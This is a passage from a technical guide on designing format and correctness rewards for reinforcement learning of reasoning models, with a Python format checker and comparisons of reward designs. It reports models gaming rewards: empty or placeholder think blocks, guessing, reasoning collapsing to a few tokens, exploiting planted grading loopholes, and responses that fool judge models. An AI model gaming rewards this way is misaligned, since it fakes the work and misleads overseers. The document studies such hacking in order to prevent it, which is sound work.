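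The last rule rejects an empty think block, but the placeholder still passes. If a designer bans that phrase, the model could learn another. Rejecting any block that mostly copies the prompt is a little more general, but it will also reject some real reasoning that begins by restating a short question.

In Python, with the four tags stored as constants, the whole check looks like this:

```python
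TAGS = [THINK_OPEN, THINK_CLOSE, ANSWER_OPEN, ANSWER_CLOSE]

def format_check(output, prefilled):
    text = THINK_OPEN + output if prefilled else output
    text = text.strip()
    if any(text.count(tag) != 1 for tag in TAGS):
        return 0                        # each tag once
    a, b, c, d = [text.index(tag) for tag in TAGS]
    if not a < b < c < d:
        return 0                        # tags in order
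    thought = text[a + len(THINK_OPEN):b].strip()
    between = text[b + len(THINK_CLOSE):c].strip()
    answer = text[c + len(ANSWER_OPEN):d].strip()
    if a != 0 or between or not text.endswith(ANSWER_CLOSE):
        return 0                        # nothing outside the blocks
    if parse_answer(answer) is None:
        return 0                        # extractable answer
    return 1 if thought else 0          # non-empty reasoning
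```

### The shortcuts in Logic-RL

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, arrived at similar rules by watching what their models did under looser ones. They trained on fewer than 5,000 generated "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each islander always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who is who. Under their early rules, they consistently saw reward hacking, and they list seven behaviours:

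- skipping the think block and answering directly
- putting the reasoning inside the answer tags
- guessing answers repeatedly without proper reasoning
- adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- giving a correct answer in an arrangement that the program couldn't extract
- returning to thinking after already giving an answer
- repeating the question, or writing phrases such as "thinking process here", in place of reasoning

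A correct answer that the program can't extract loses reward, so it is closer to a parsing failure than a hack. Returning to the reasoning after a hasty answer might even be useful self-correction, but it makes the output hard to grade. The placeholder phrase probably comes from the prompt, which shows the layout with "reasoning process here" between the think tags.

Xie and colleagues tightened the rules in response. Each tag had to appear once and in the right order, the thinking had to include genuine reasoning, and the conclusion had to be extractable and readable. The format score was 1 for a correct layout and −1 otherwise. If an output passed, the program gave its answer 2 for a full match, −1.5 for a mismatch, and −2 if it was missing or unparseable. With the format score included, a correct answer earned 3 and a wrong one earned −0.5.

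They call the resulting reward system "nearly unhackable", and the training results are consistent with this. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 0.19 to 0.89, and its outputs grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first thousand steps, so it evidently wasn't leaving its think block empty. But the paper doesn't give counts for the seven behaviours, test the rules separately, or explain how a program would recognise "genuine reasoning". Much of the resistance to hacking may come from the puzzles themselves. A random guess is right one time in eight with three islanders and one time in 128 with seven, so a model that skips the reasoning will usually lose the correctness reward as well. The same rules might work less well on a task where guesses often succeed.

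Strict rules also limited the choice of starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B strongly tended to write blocks of Python code, which broke the required layout. Removing the system prompt and penalising certain kinds of markup didn't fully stop this, so Xie and colleagues used a different model.

### Prefilled tags

Xie and colleagues recommend prefilling the opening think tag because this makes the layout much easier for a base model to follow. msr2000, a contributor to DeepSeek's model page on Hugging Face, warned there that the finished R1 models tend to produce an empty think block for certain queries, which can hurt their performance, and similarly advised users to force every response to begin with the opening tag and a line break. This makes an empty block less likely but can't rule it out, since the model can still close the tag immediately.

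Prefilling the opening think tag makes it part of the prompt, and reward functions usually receive only the text the model generates after the prompt. A format check that expects the opening tag then fails every output.

This happened to the developers of Open R1, Hugging Face's reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen and Llama models learned to satisfy their format reward almost immediately, but the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs never seemed to. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, lewtun traced the problem to the chat template, which turns a list of messages into the text a model reads. DeepSeek's template put the opening think tag in the prompt. It also deleted everything before the closing think tag when it formatted a finished response, so applying the template before scoring removed the reasoning. The simplest fix in the discussion was to add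 the missing tag to the output before checking it, as the `prefilled` option does in the code above. The developers also concluded that these models probably didn't need a format reward.

The failure is hard to notice because the run doesn't crash. If the rewards are simply added, a format reward of 0 for every output leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and training continues as if there were no format reward. The damage is worse if a correct answer counts only when the format check passes, because every output then gets a total reward of 0.

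A format reward can also stay at zero for reasons other than a broken check. Another Open R1 developer saw this with a small SmolLM2 model, which had learned the layout when training began with a warm-up, a phase of deliberately small updates, but failed to after the developer removed it. The quickest way to tell a broken check from a model that isn't learning is to write one correct output by hand and run it through the complete scoring code, including the template, before training starts.

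Templates can also create empty blocks. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, the Qwen3 template adds an empty think block in front of an assistant message that contains only a tool call. Once the tool's reply is added to the conversation, the template formats the same message without the block. A count of empty blocks in training logs should therefore include only those the model generated.

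### Partial credit for each tag

A strict check provides no learning signal early in training if no output in a group has the complete layout. Partial credit rewards each part the model gets right, so an output with three of the four tags scores higher than one with none.

*SATQuest* (2025), which trains models on logic problems, uses code adapted from Open R1 that gives 0.25 for each tag that appears exactly once. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) uses a harsher version for a layout with thinking and solution tags. It adds 0.5 for each tag that appears exactly once and subtracts 1 for each missing or duplicated tag. The table applies both formulas to some incomplete and empty outputs.

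| Output | *SATQuest* | Ahmadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An opening think tag and no other tags | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| Both think tags, no answer tags | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Three of the four tags | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| All four tags in the wrong order | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All four tags with nothing between them | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All four tags with good reasoning and an answer | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The last three rows show how a model can earn partial credit by writing the tags and leaving out the work. The upper rows show a different weakness: under the *SATQuest* formula, an output that stops after its think block earns half the credit without giving an answer. The heavier penalty for missing tags reduces the reward for incomplete outputs and widens the gap between three tags and four from 0.25 to 1.5.

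*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* handles the order problem by adding separate scores. Its layout has six tags, for perception, thinking and answering. Each tag scores 0.5 if it appears exactly once and −0.5 otherwise, the correct order adds 1, and starting and ending with the right tags are also scored. These scores are meant to give a smoother signal than a pass-or-fail check, but an output with all six tags in the right order and no content still gets the maximum format score.

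*SATQuest* also has a graded version of the rule against text outside the blocks, in which the reward is the fraction of the output's length that matches the required layout. If 200 characters match and 800 characters of garbage follow, the reward is 0.2. This discourages trailing text without reducing the reward to 0 for one stray sentence. But an output of only the four tags matches completely and scores 1, and a long think block reduces the penalty for the same amount of garbage. The pattern also allows at most one space or line break between the two blocks, so a good output with a blank line there scores 0.

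Partial credit is most useful as a temporary aid. Once most outputs have all four tags, those outputs get the same graded score, and the designer can switch to the strict check without lowering the reward for many of them.

### Runs in which the reasoning disappeared

Developers have reported several runs in which reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The clearest case is in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. The reward was 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 for including the think tag and 0.5 for including "Answer:".

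After more than 20,000 training steps, the outputs became much longer and the reward fell sharply. The average length then dropped to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. Nine tokens left room for the required markers, a prediction and little else. The long outputs may have caused this drop in length, because an output that reached the 3,600-token limit before giving its prediction would have lost both rewards, which made very short outputs safer.

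Losing the reasoning seems to have had little effect on accuracy. The model trained this way scored 72.7% on the test set. A version first trained on written reasoning, which kept producing coherent text, scored 71.4%, and a model trained to give only the label scored 77.1%. Since reasoning brought no advantage on this task, the correctness reward did not favor keeping it, and the format reward required only the tags.

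In other cases, too, the model could reach the answer without working it out. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model that received the complete hint during training quickly earned a high reward with outputs of only a few tokens. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted a loophole in the grading of programming problems, so that any solution containing the keyword "else" passed. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to exploit it and stopped writing any reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) shows the same decline without a planted loophole. Under ordinary GRPO, the average length of responses to questions about audio fell steadily to nearly zero.

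A reward can also directly push the model toward degenerate outputs. One reward that Ahmadi and colleagues tested gave a 5-point bonus for a correct answer with no more than 30 words of thinking. The model learned to write a nearly empty thinking block followed by an arbitrary number. Almost every output had a readable answer, but 1,270 of the 1,319 test answers were wrong. Requiring a correct answer for the bonus had little effect because the model was so rarely right early in training.

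It's hard to say how common such collapses are, because each report covers only one run or a handful, and developers who fix a problem early may never write about it. *Logic-RL* says only that reward hacking appeared consistently under its early rules, and DeepSeek's warning refers to "certain queries". The cases suggest that the risk is higher when the model can get the answer from memory, from a hint or by a lucky guess, and lower when a correct answer depends on many steps.

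### Models that are meant to skip reasoning

A short or empty think block isn't always a fault, because reasoning takes time and costs money, and some developers train models to skip it on easy questions. In *Ring-Zero*, the final training stage teaches one model three levels of effort, which the user selects in the system prompt. The lowest level still averages about 2,400 tokens on the mathematics benchmarks.

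*Think in Blocks* (Zhu, Chen and Mao, 2025) allows the model to skip reasoning on trivial problems. The model first declares how many blocks of reasoning it will write, which can be 0, then writes them, then answers. The reward includes a bonus for declaring zero, penalties for more and longer blocks, and a penalty proportional to the difference between the declared number and the actual one. If the model declares three blocks and writes one, that last penalty is based on a difference of two.

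To keep the bonus from encouraging laziness, Zhu and colleagues scale it and the penalties by a factor that depends on the model's recent accuracy *p*:

$$h = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{p - a}{b - a}\right)\right)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the lower and upper accuracy thresholds. With invented values of 0.5 and 0.9, the factor is 0 up to 50% accuracy, 0.5 at 70%, and 1 from 90% upwards. Until the model can answer well, it has little to gain from skipping its reasoning. The 30-word bonus that Ahmadi and colleagues tested had no such delay, which probably explains why it did so much damage.

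*SAIL-RL* (2025) scores whether the model was right to reason or to answer directly, as well as the quality of the reasoning and the answer. It multiplies the three scores, so a failure in any one reduces their product to zero.

For models like these, the rule that the think block must contain text is wrong. The check should accept an empty block only when the model has declared that it will not reason or the user has chosen that mode. Training logs can help tell the two cases apart. A model that skips reasoning by design should do so mainly on easy problems and keep its accuracy there. In the forecasting run, by contrast, the average output fell to nine tokens across the whole task.

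### Minimum lengths and other tests of content

Requiring a minimum amount of text can discourage empty blocks, but a model can meet the requirement by repeating itself. The forecasting model's developers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy. The model then repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. A fixed minimum also penalises reasoning that should be short, such as the reasoning for 12 × 7 in the table above, which takes under 50 characters.

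Fine-tuning on written reasoning before reinforcement learning did work in that project. The model then kept producing coherent reasoning when trained with the DAPO algorithm, but with Dr. GRPO the reasoning still shrank and often ended up as a superficial excuse, such as claiming that one idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. A sentence like that would pass any reasonable rule about length, repetition or placeholder phrases.

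Adding an upper limit on length creates a different problem. Ahmadi and colleagues' model reached 43.8% accuracy with only the three rewards that were part of every run. When they added a reward of 3 for thinking between 100 and 400 characters long and −1 for anything else, accuracy ended at 9.4%, because harder problems needed more room and the model learned to stop halfway through them. Another candidate reward, meant to discourage copying, subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the thinking. The model learned to avoid writing the right number while it reasoned and then guessed, and accuracy fell to 5.5%.

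Their most successful candidate was a crude count of the lines in the thinking block, regardless of content. It gave 3 points for at least three lines of text, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if the block was missing or empty. Adding it to the three standard rewards raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school word problems from 43.8% to 64.9%.

Ahmadi and colleagues recognised that this reward invites padding and audited the trained model's 1,319 test outputs. The thinking blocks averaged 6.13 lines, about twice what the reward required. Correct outputs had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 versus 5.51 on average) and a larger share of lines with an arithmetic step (0.63 versus 0.51). They argue that if the model were padding its output with empty lines, these figures would be similar for the two groups or reversed, so the simplest padding hypothesis lacks support.

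The audit is reassuring about gross abuse, but the abuse it tests for was never very likely, because the reward function counts only lines that contain text and blank lines would have earned nothing. The model would have had to pad with short, useless lines, and the arithmetic figures are better evidence against that. A comparison with a model trained without the line reward would be more informative. If that model solved problems in four lines and this one used six for the same steps, the reward would have added only line breaks. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that subtler hacks remain possible.

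They also checked how much the measured accuracy depended on tags. The normal test counts an answer only if it is inside the solution tags. The flexible version searches the whole output for a number when the strict search fails. For the five largest combinations of rewards, accuracy rose by only 0.012 to 0.020 under flexible extraction. For a combination of three discovered rewards, it rose by 0.092, from 0.585 to 0.677, which put it level with the larger ones. That model could do the mathematics just as well but often put its answer in the wrong kind of tag. The published re-scoring doesn't include the run with only the standard rewards, so better formatting could also explain part of the jump from 43.8% to 64.9%.

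### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Every rule so far tests whether certain text is present, but none can establish that the model used the text to reach its answer. A model that remembers 12 × 7 = 84 can write three correct lines about sevens and then give the answer it already had. The output is identical to one where the model used those lines to get the answer, so no check that reads only the output can tell the two cases apart.

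To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it, one can change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway, close the think block, open the answer block and have the model answer at once. They repeat this at several cut-off points and plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. If the answer depends on the full reasoning, the reward stays low until near the end. If the model had the answer from the start, the reward is high almost immediately, and the area under the curve is large.

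They tested this on models trained with planted loopholes, such as the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The area under the curve rose once a model began to exploit the loophole, while the length of its reasoning was not a useful warning sign. In one of the mathematics settings, the method identified exploiting outputs with an F1 score close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. Models also answer easy problems early, so they use the untrained model's average as the threshold. The method needs reasoning to cut, so they had to leave out the small model that wrote none.

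Yang and colleagues measure something similar with probabilities. They compare how likely the model finds its own answer *y* with and without the reasoning *z*, given the problem *x*:

$$\Delta\ell = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}) - \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.9 after its reasoning and 0.3 without it, the difference in log-probability is log 3, or about 1.1. For an empty block or a placeholder that the model ignores, the difference is near 0. Unlike a format check, this measure can detect text that has no effect on the answer.

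The measure is still a poor reward by itself. Reasoning that leads confidently to 85 makes the answer 85 more likely, so a wrong answer can score well, and a think block that just states the answer would too. Yang and colleagues use the measure as a small bonus to encourage exploration, and they give it only for correct mathematics answers where their method had steered the reasoning. When they gave it regardless of correctness, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 65.6% to 64.6%, a small change but in the expected direction. Giving the bonus more weight also made training less stable.

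A designer can instead have another language model judge the reasoning, which can catch irrelevant or circular arguments that a pattern match would miss. The audio project did this with written scoring criteria, and its responses stopped shrinking. But without a length penalty they grew without limit, so the developers needed both the judge's score and the penalty to keep the length steady.

Judges are also easy to fool in ways that resemble the placeholder problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a response containing only an opener such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", or even a single punctuation mark, could get a model judge to mark an answer correct. This worked on leading general models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, and on models trained specifically to grade answers. The judges tested compared an answer with a reference, and judges of reasoning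 quality may behave differently. Even so, a designer should test a judge on empty reasoning before relying on it to catch such outputs.

Training optimizes any measure included in the reward, so it is often better to leave these measures out and use them for monitoring. A designer can log the median length of the think block, the share of blocks under about 20 tokens and the share of repeated sentences, separately for easy and hard problems. The truncation test takes more compute, but a few hundred outputs from each saved checkpoint should be enough to see a trend. In the forecasting run, the reward curve alone would have looked like a recovery, but the plot of output length showed that the reasoning had disappeared.

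## Combining the format reward with the correctness reward

The answer check and the format check each return a score, and the designer has to turn the two into one reward. In the formulas below, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *f* is 1 if the output passes the format check and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the format weight. Most recipes use one of four designs or a mixture of them:

- The sum, $R = c + wf$, adds the format reward whatever the answer.
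- The sequential rule, $R = f(w + c)$, scores the answer only if the layout passes, and the layout earns a little by itself.
- The gate, $R = cf$, multiplies the two scores, so layout alone earns nothing.
- The penalty, $R = cf - k(1 - f)$, gives every badly formatted output a negative score, −*k*, and scores the others on correctness alone.

The table gives the total reward for each outcome, assuming that the program can read an answer even when the layout is wrong.

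| Outcome | Sum | Sequential rule | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 1 + *w* | 1 + *w* | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, not formatted | 1 | 0 | 0 | −*k* |
| Wrong, formatted | *w* | *w* | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, not formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −*k* |

Suppose a group of four contains one output of each kind, with *w* = 0.1 and *k* = 1. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| Outcome | Sum | Sequential rule | Gate | Penalty |
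|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | +1.09 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Correct, not formatted | +0.90 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, formatted | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, not formatted | −1.09 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

Only the sum makes the correct but unformatted answer more probable, and only the penalty makes the wrong but formatted one more probable. The sequential rule and the gate have similar effects here because the group contains an output that is both correct and properly formatted. In a group where every answer is wrong, the sequential rule still gives formatted outputs a higher reward, while the gate gives every output 0 and produces no update.

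### Adding the two rewards

When the two rewards are added, a right answer keeps its correctness reward even if its format is wrong, so addition is the most lenient design for a model that hasn't learned the layout. This holds even when the format check is strict, as it is in *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *VeriLogic* trained models on logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. The model argues for each of the three possibilities in turn and then gives its final answer. The format part of the reward is 0 if any required field is missing, duplicated, out of order or unreadable.

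The total reward is a weighted sum of an answer part and a format part. Any format violation sets the format part to zero, but a response with a duplicated section still earns the answer part if its final answer is readable and correct. If the program can't read the final answer, the response loses both parts. The paper doesn't give the weights, so we can't tell how much a violation lowers the reward compared with a wrong answer.

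Chen and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether adding the format reward to the correctness reward was a good choice. With this combined reward and ordinary GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score across six sets of logic problems rose from 90.0% to 92.7%. A control run that gave every response a random reward reached 91.9%. With 1,700 test questions, the 0.8-point difference between the two trained models could be noise.

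*MindCube* (2025) tested the two rewards separately and together while training a vision-language model to answer questions about a space seen from a few viewpoints. The combined reward gave 5 for a correct answer and 1 for a valid format, which is a sum with *w* = 0.2. Adding the format reward brought no gain, as accuracy was 49.5% with both rewards and 50.8% with the answer reward alone. The format reward alone raised accuracy from 40.6% to 45.1%, perhaps because the scoring program could parse more of the answers.

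*Mental-R1* adds a format reward of +α or −α to an answer reward of +η or −η. Correcting the format raises the total by 2α and correcting the answer raises it by 2η, so the weight of format relative to correctness is α/η. A correct answer in the wrong format scores higher than a wrong answer in the right format only if η is larger than α. *Mental-R1* uses a larger η for rarer labels and smaller datasets, which reduces the relative weight of format on those examples.

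### Scoring the answer only after the layout passes

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used the sequential rule to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on stories and conversations that test whether a reader can track what each character believes. An output received 0.1 for putting its reasoning in think tags and its answer in answer tags. The program checked the answer only if the format was right, and added 1 if the answer was correct. The possible totals were therefore 1.1, 0.1 and 0, and a correct answer outside the tags received 0.

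This reward differs from a sum with *w* = 0.1 only for correct answers in the wrong layout. If the parser can't find an answer without the layout, *c* is already 0 for those outputs, and the two designs are identical. Many recipes that nominally add the rewards therefore follow the sequential rule in practice, at least for the answer tags. The two designs still differ for elements that the parser ignores, such as the think tags.

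The trained models did very well on the kinds of question they had practised, with accuracy on one dataset rising from 27.0% to 91.5%. On a held-out benchmark, they all scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, close to the untrained model's 59.2%. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had learned statistical patterns in the training data. None of the four designs would have prevented this, because they all give the full reward to a shortcut that produces the right answer inside the right tags.

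### Penalising bad layout

In GRPO, a format penalty is often equivalent to a format reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so adding the same number to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding *k* to each entry in the penalty column gives 1 + *k*, 0, *k* and 0, which is the sequential rule with *w* = *k*. The −1 for bad layout in the second table therefore has the same effect as the sequential rule with *w* = 1, which gives formatted wrong answers a reward of 1. A penalty of −1, like the one in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, should be judged as a large format reward.

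Some published penalties are larger still. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives −2 to any output that breaks the required format. Other outputs get an answer score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a length factor in the same range. A reply that fully achieves its goal but has one misplaced tag therefore scores lower than a correctly formatted reply that achieves nothing, which scores about 0. This is equivalent to adding a format reward of 2 to an answer reward of at most 1.

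*Think Twice* uses the same form. It gives malformed outputs a fixed negative reward and gives an outcome reward only to well-formed ones, so that the model learns the format first. This works only if the model produces the correct format often enough to learn that it avoids the penalty.

A designer can soften the penalty by subtracting it from the correctness reward, so that $R = c - k(1 - f)$. This is equivalent to a sum with $w = k$. With $k = 0.2$, a correct answer in the wrong format scores 0.8, while a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.

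*From Storage to Access* (2026) distinguishes small formatting errors from serious ones. Its reward for answering questions includes a small bonus for the required format and a penalty for malformed output. Only severe malformation overrides the answer score, so that an output the program can't parse never earns a reward. This seems sensible whenever the format check can distinguish small errors from severe ones, because a stray sentence after the answer tags shouldn't be penalized as heavily as an unreadable answer.

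### Multiplying instead of adding

The gate gives no reward for a wrong answer, even if it is formatted correctly. A model can still get the reward by leaving the tags empty and guessing the right answer. The gate also has no weight to tune.

The gate's main drawback appears at the start of training. In the earlier cold-start example, where 1% of outputs parsed, the model could learn the layout from about 19 of 128 groups under a sum or a sequential rule, but from only about one under a gate.

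A gate can also withhold reward from correct answers that the program can read. Suppose a model answers 30% of problems correctly and, independently, uses the layout 20% of the time. With the correctness reward alone, about 94% of groups of eight outputs contain a rewarded one. With a gate, only 6% of outputs are rewarded, and the share of groups containing one falls to about 39%.

If the parser already requires the layout, *c* is 0 whenever *f* is 0, so the gated reward *cf* equals *c*. The gate changes the reward only when a correct answer breaks a format rule that the parser doesn't check. In the 12 × 7 example, where the model put 84 in answer tags but left out the think tags, a gate would lower the reward from 1 to 0. A milder version, $R = c(1 + wf)$ with a small *w*, gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer in the wrong layout, and $1 + w$ for a correct answer in the right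 layout.

#### Chapter 11 of *What Broke & Why*

In chapter 11 of *What Broke & Why*, Verma gives a practitioner's account of switching from adding the two rewards to multiplying them. The problems are too hard for the model, so the developer adds a small reward for showing the work and boxing the answer, alongside a larger one for being correct, hoping to give the model something to improve on early. The model soon writes confident, neatly boxed wrong answers, which produces the misleading rise in total reward mentioned earlier. Verma notes that people on community forums often ask whether this pattern is a bug.

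Verma multiplies the format score by the correctness score so that a wrong answer earns no extra reward for being boxed.

This is one person's account of training on between one and eight GPUs, and the chapter doesn't give a model, a dataset or before-and-after accuracy for this failure. It is better evidence that the failure occurs than that multiplying the rewards fixes it. Once every output has a boxed answer, the added format reward is the same for the whole group, and GRPO subtracts it out. The model then stops improving because it has no correct answers to learn from, and multiplying the rewards wouldn't change that. It would at least keep the reward curve flat, so the developer would notice the problem sooner.

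In chapter 6, Verma describes a run on a task far beyond the model, where the reward curve was flat at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. That setup learned when training began with an easier task and the difficulty increased gradually. In a later chapter, Verma writes that the gate is "a fix for reward hacking, not for cold start". For a model that almost never succeeds, Verma recommends fine-tuning first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

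The same book has firmer evidence for gating from a 4-billion-parameter search agent. Its reward was the answer's word overlap (F1) with the reference plus a score for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. By about step 1,000, the training score was around 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum output length didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

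The replacement multiplied everything except the answer score by a smooth gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \, \sigma(F_1) \, B$$

Here *B* combines the other four parts, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier on *B* is therefore 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Malformed tool calls don't lower the reward when the answer is completely wrong, so the model can learn call syntax from this reward only through attempts with at least partly correct answers.

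In a later comparison, a version without the gate did worse but didn't collapse. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Verma reports two 500-question evaluations of the best agent, one at about 30.8% and the other at about 23.1%. Layout was also only a small part of the reward, most of which concerned search behaviour.

#### Other comparisons of adding and multiplying

*Self-Harmony* (2025) comes closest to comparing addition and multiplication for a format reward. It trains a model on answers that the model itself has selected as probably correct, and its reward includes terms for format and diversity. The paper compares a multiplicative reward with an additive one whose weights were set to match each term's influence in the multiplicative version. Both reached similar accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, though the multiplicative version improved slightly faster early on.

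Adding and multiplying can give more different results when the second reward measures something other than layout. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the result of a checking program with a score from a discriminator, a network trained to recognise whether an output resembles human demonstrations. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying gave similar results. Multiplying did much better on a coding version of the Countdown number puzzle, where the model could easily cheat the checking program. The discriminator could detect the cheating, and multiplying by its low score removed the reward. A format check couldn't detect it, because a cheating solution can have perfect tags.

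In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), which trains models to control smart homes, adding several scores instead of multiplying them lowered overall accuracy by 4.62%. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that adding a reward for brevity made responses shrink rapidly and performance drop sharply at every weight tested, while using the brevity reward as a multiplier avoided this. The paper explains that a model can pursue an added term independently of the task. This applies less to format rewards, because a model can gain no more from them once its tags are right, while it can keep gaining from brevity until its answer is empty.

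### Gates that leave the format reward outside

Several recent recipes multiply the scores for reasoning and correctness but still add the format reward. The total in *SAIL-RL*, which trains models to answer questions about images, is:

$$R = 0.9 \times (R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{think}} \times R_{\text{answer}}) + 0.1 \times R_{\text{format}}$$

The judgment score is 1 if the model chooses correctly whether to reason and 0 if it doesn't. The answer score is also either 1 or 0. The thinking score is the average of three pass-or-fail verdicts from a Gemini model on whether the reasoning is logical, whether it is factually grounded and whether it supports the answer. The table gives some examples.

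| Output | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.0 |
| Right, but the reasoning fails one of its three checks | 0.7 |
| Lucky guess that skipped needed reasoning, good layout | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, good layout | 0.1 |
| Everything right except the layout | 0.9 |

The developers write that this design prevents the model from earning reward through shortcuts. That is true of the product of the two rewards, but any correctly formatted output still earns 0.1, whether or not its answer is correct. This probably did little harm, because they had already fine-tuned the model on 400,000 examples in the required format. The product protects against unsupported answers, and the added 0.1 discourages the model from drifting away from the format it has learned.

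*StructReward* (2026) uses similar proportions. It gives 0.10 for format and 0.25 for a correct answer. If the answer is correct, it also gives up to about 0.86 for reasoning steps that match a reference and agree with the final answer. A formatted wrong answer therefore gets 0.10 regardless of its steps, and a formatted correct answer with no matching steps gets 0.35.

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a format reward even when the model's answer is wrong. The model searches for evidence and then labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A correct label earns 2 points, but for supported and refuted claims the model gets both points only if it cites all the reference evidence. It gets 1 point if it cites more than half, and none otherwise. The evidence itself earns up to 1 point, and correct formatting earns another. A well-formatted output with a wrong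 label and no useful evidence therefore gets 1 point out of a possible 4.

Without the evidence condition, the Qwen model began to cite complete evidence much less often after about 60 steps, and both the Qwen and Llama models verified claims less accurately. With only three labels, a guess is often right, so requiring evidence adds a check against guessing that neither the label nor the layout can provide. For tasks like this, gating the correctness reward on evidence may help more than gating it on tags.

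### Changing the design during training

Models usually learn the format well before they learn the task. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, the format reward quickly levelled off while accuracy kept improving. This suggests rewarding format first, then switching to a reward that focuses on whether the answer is correct.

*R1-Searcher* trains the model in two stages. The first uses 350 questions and ignores whether the answers are correct. The model earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the right format. The second stage uses about 8,100 questions, drops the search reward and scores the answer from 0 to 1 by word overlap. It also subtracts 2 for a format error, so a perfect answer in the wrong format scores −1, while a wrong answer in the right format scores 0. This penalty would be risky for an untrained model, but the model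 has already learned the format in the first stage.

The best evidence for the schedule is the run without its first stage, in which Llama stopped searching and answered directly. That run removed both the search reward and the early format reward, so it doesn't show which mattered. The search reward seems more likely, because Llama stopped searching. A base model also occasionally wrote nonsense late in training with the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy switched off. Some pressure on format may therefore be worth keeping after the model has learned it.

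*Lucy* (2025), a search model small enough for mobile devices, reverses the order. In its first stage, a wrong answer earns no reward, while a correct one also earns credit for tool use, format and other behaviour, with a weight of 0.2 on format and 3.0 on efficient searching. The second stage refines formatting and accuracy. This order can work only if the starting model already gets some answers right. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) moves from rewarding image descriptions to rewarding correct answers, but keeps format at 0.1 of the total reward in both stages.

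Switching from a sum to a gate late in training changes GRPO's advantages only in groups where some outputs have the wrong layout. If every output in a group has the right layout, the sum adds the same *w* to all of them, and the advantages are the same as they would be with a gate. A correct answer that fails the format check loses *w* under the sum and its whole reward under the gate, so the switch mainly increases the penalty for the remaining format errors. Before switching, a designer should count how many correct answers still fail the check and read some of them. If the failures are mostly due to stray sentences or an overly strict pattern, the designer should fix the check first.

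### Matching the design to the starting model

The sum is the safest choice for a base model that solves some problems but rarely uses the layout, with *w* well below 1 and a parser that can find answers outside the tags. The model can then learn from every correct answer while it picks up the layout. If the parser must be strict, the sum behaves like the sequential rule. A gate or a large penalty is a poor choice for this model.

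An instruct model that already uses the layout most of the time can start with any of the designs, as long as any format penalty is small. The gate is a good option here if the format check covers think tags or other elements that the parser ignores, because it enforces them without rewarding wrong answers. If the check covers only what the parser needs, the correctness reward alone has the same effect.

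Even strict format rules are fairly safe once the model has been fine-tuned on the layout. *Reason-KE++* (2025), for instance, first fine-tunes its model and then scores an output's reasoning and answer only if the output passes a format check. Few correct attempts should fail such a check after fine-tuning, and those that do are more likely to have real defects.

None of the four designs will help a model that formats its answers well but almost never gets them right.

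## Choosing the weight

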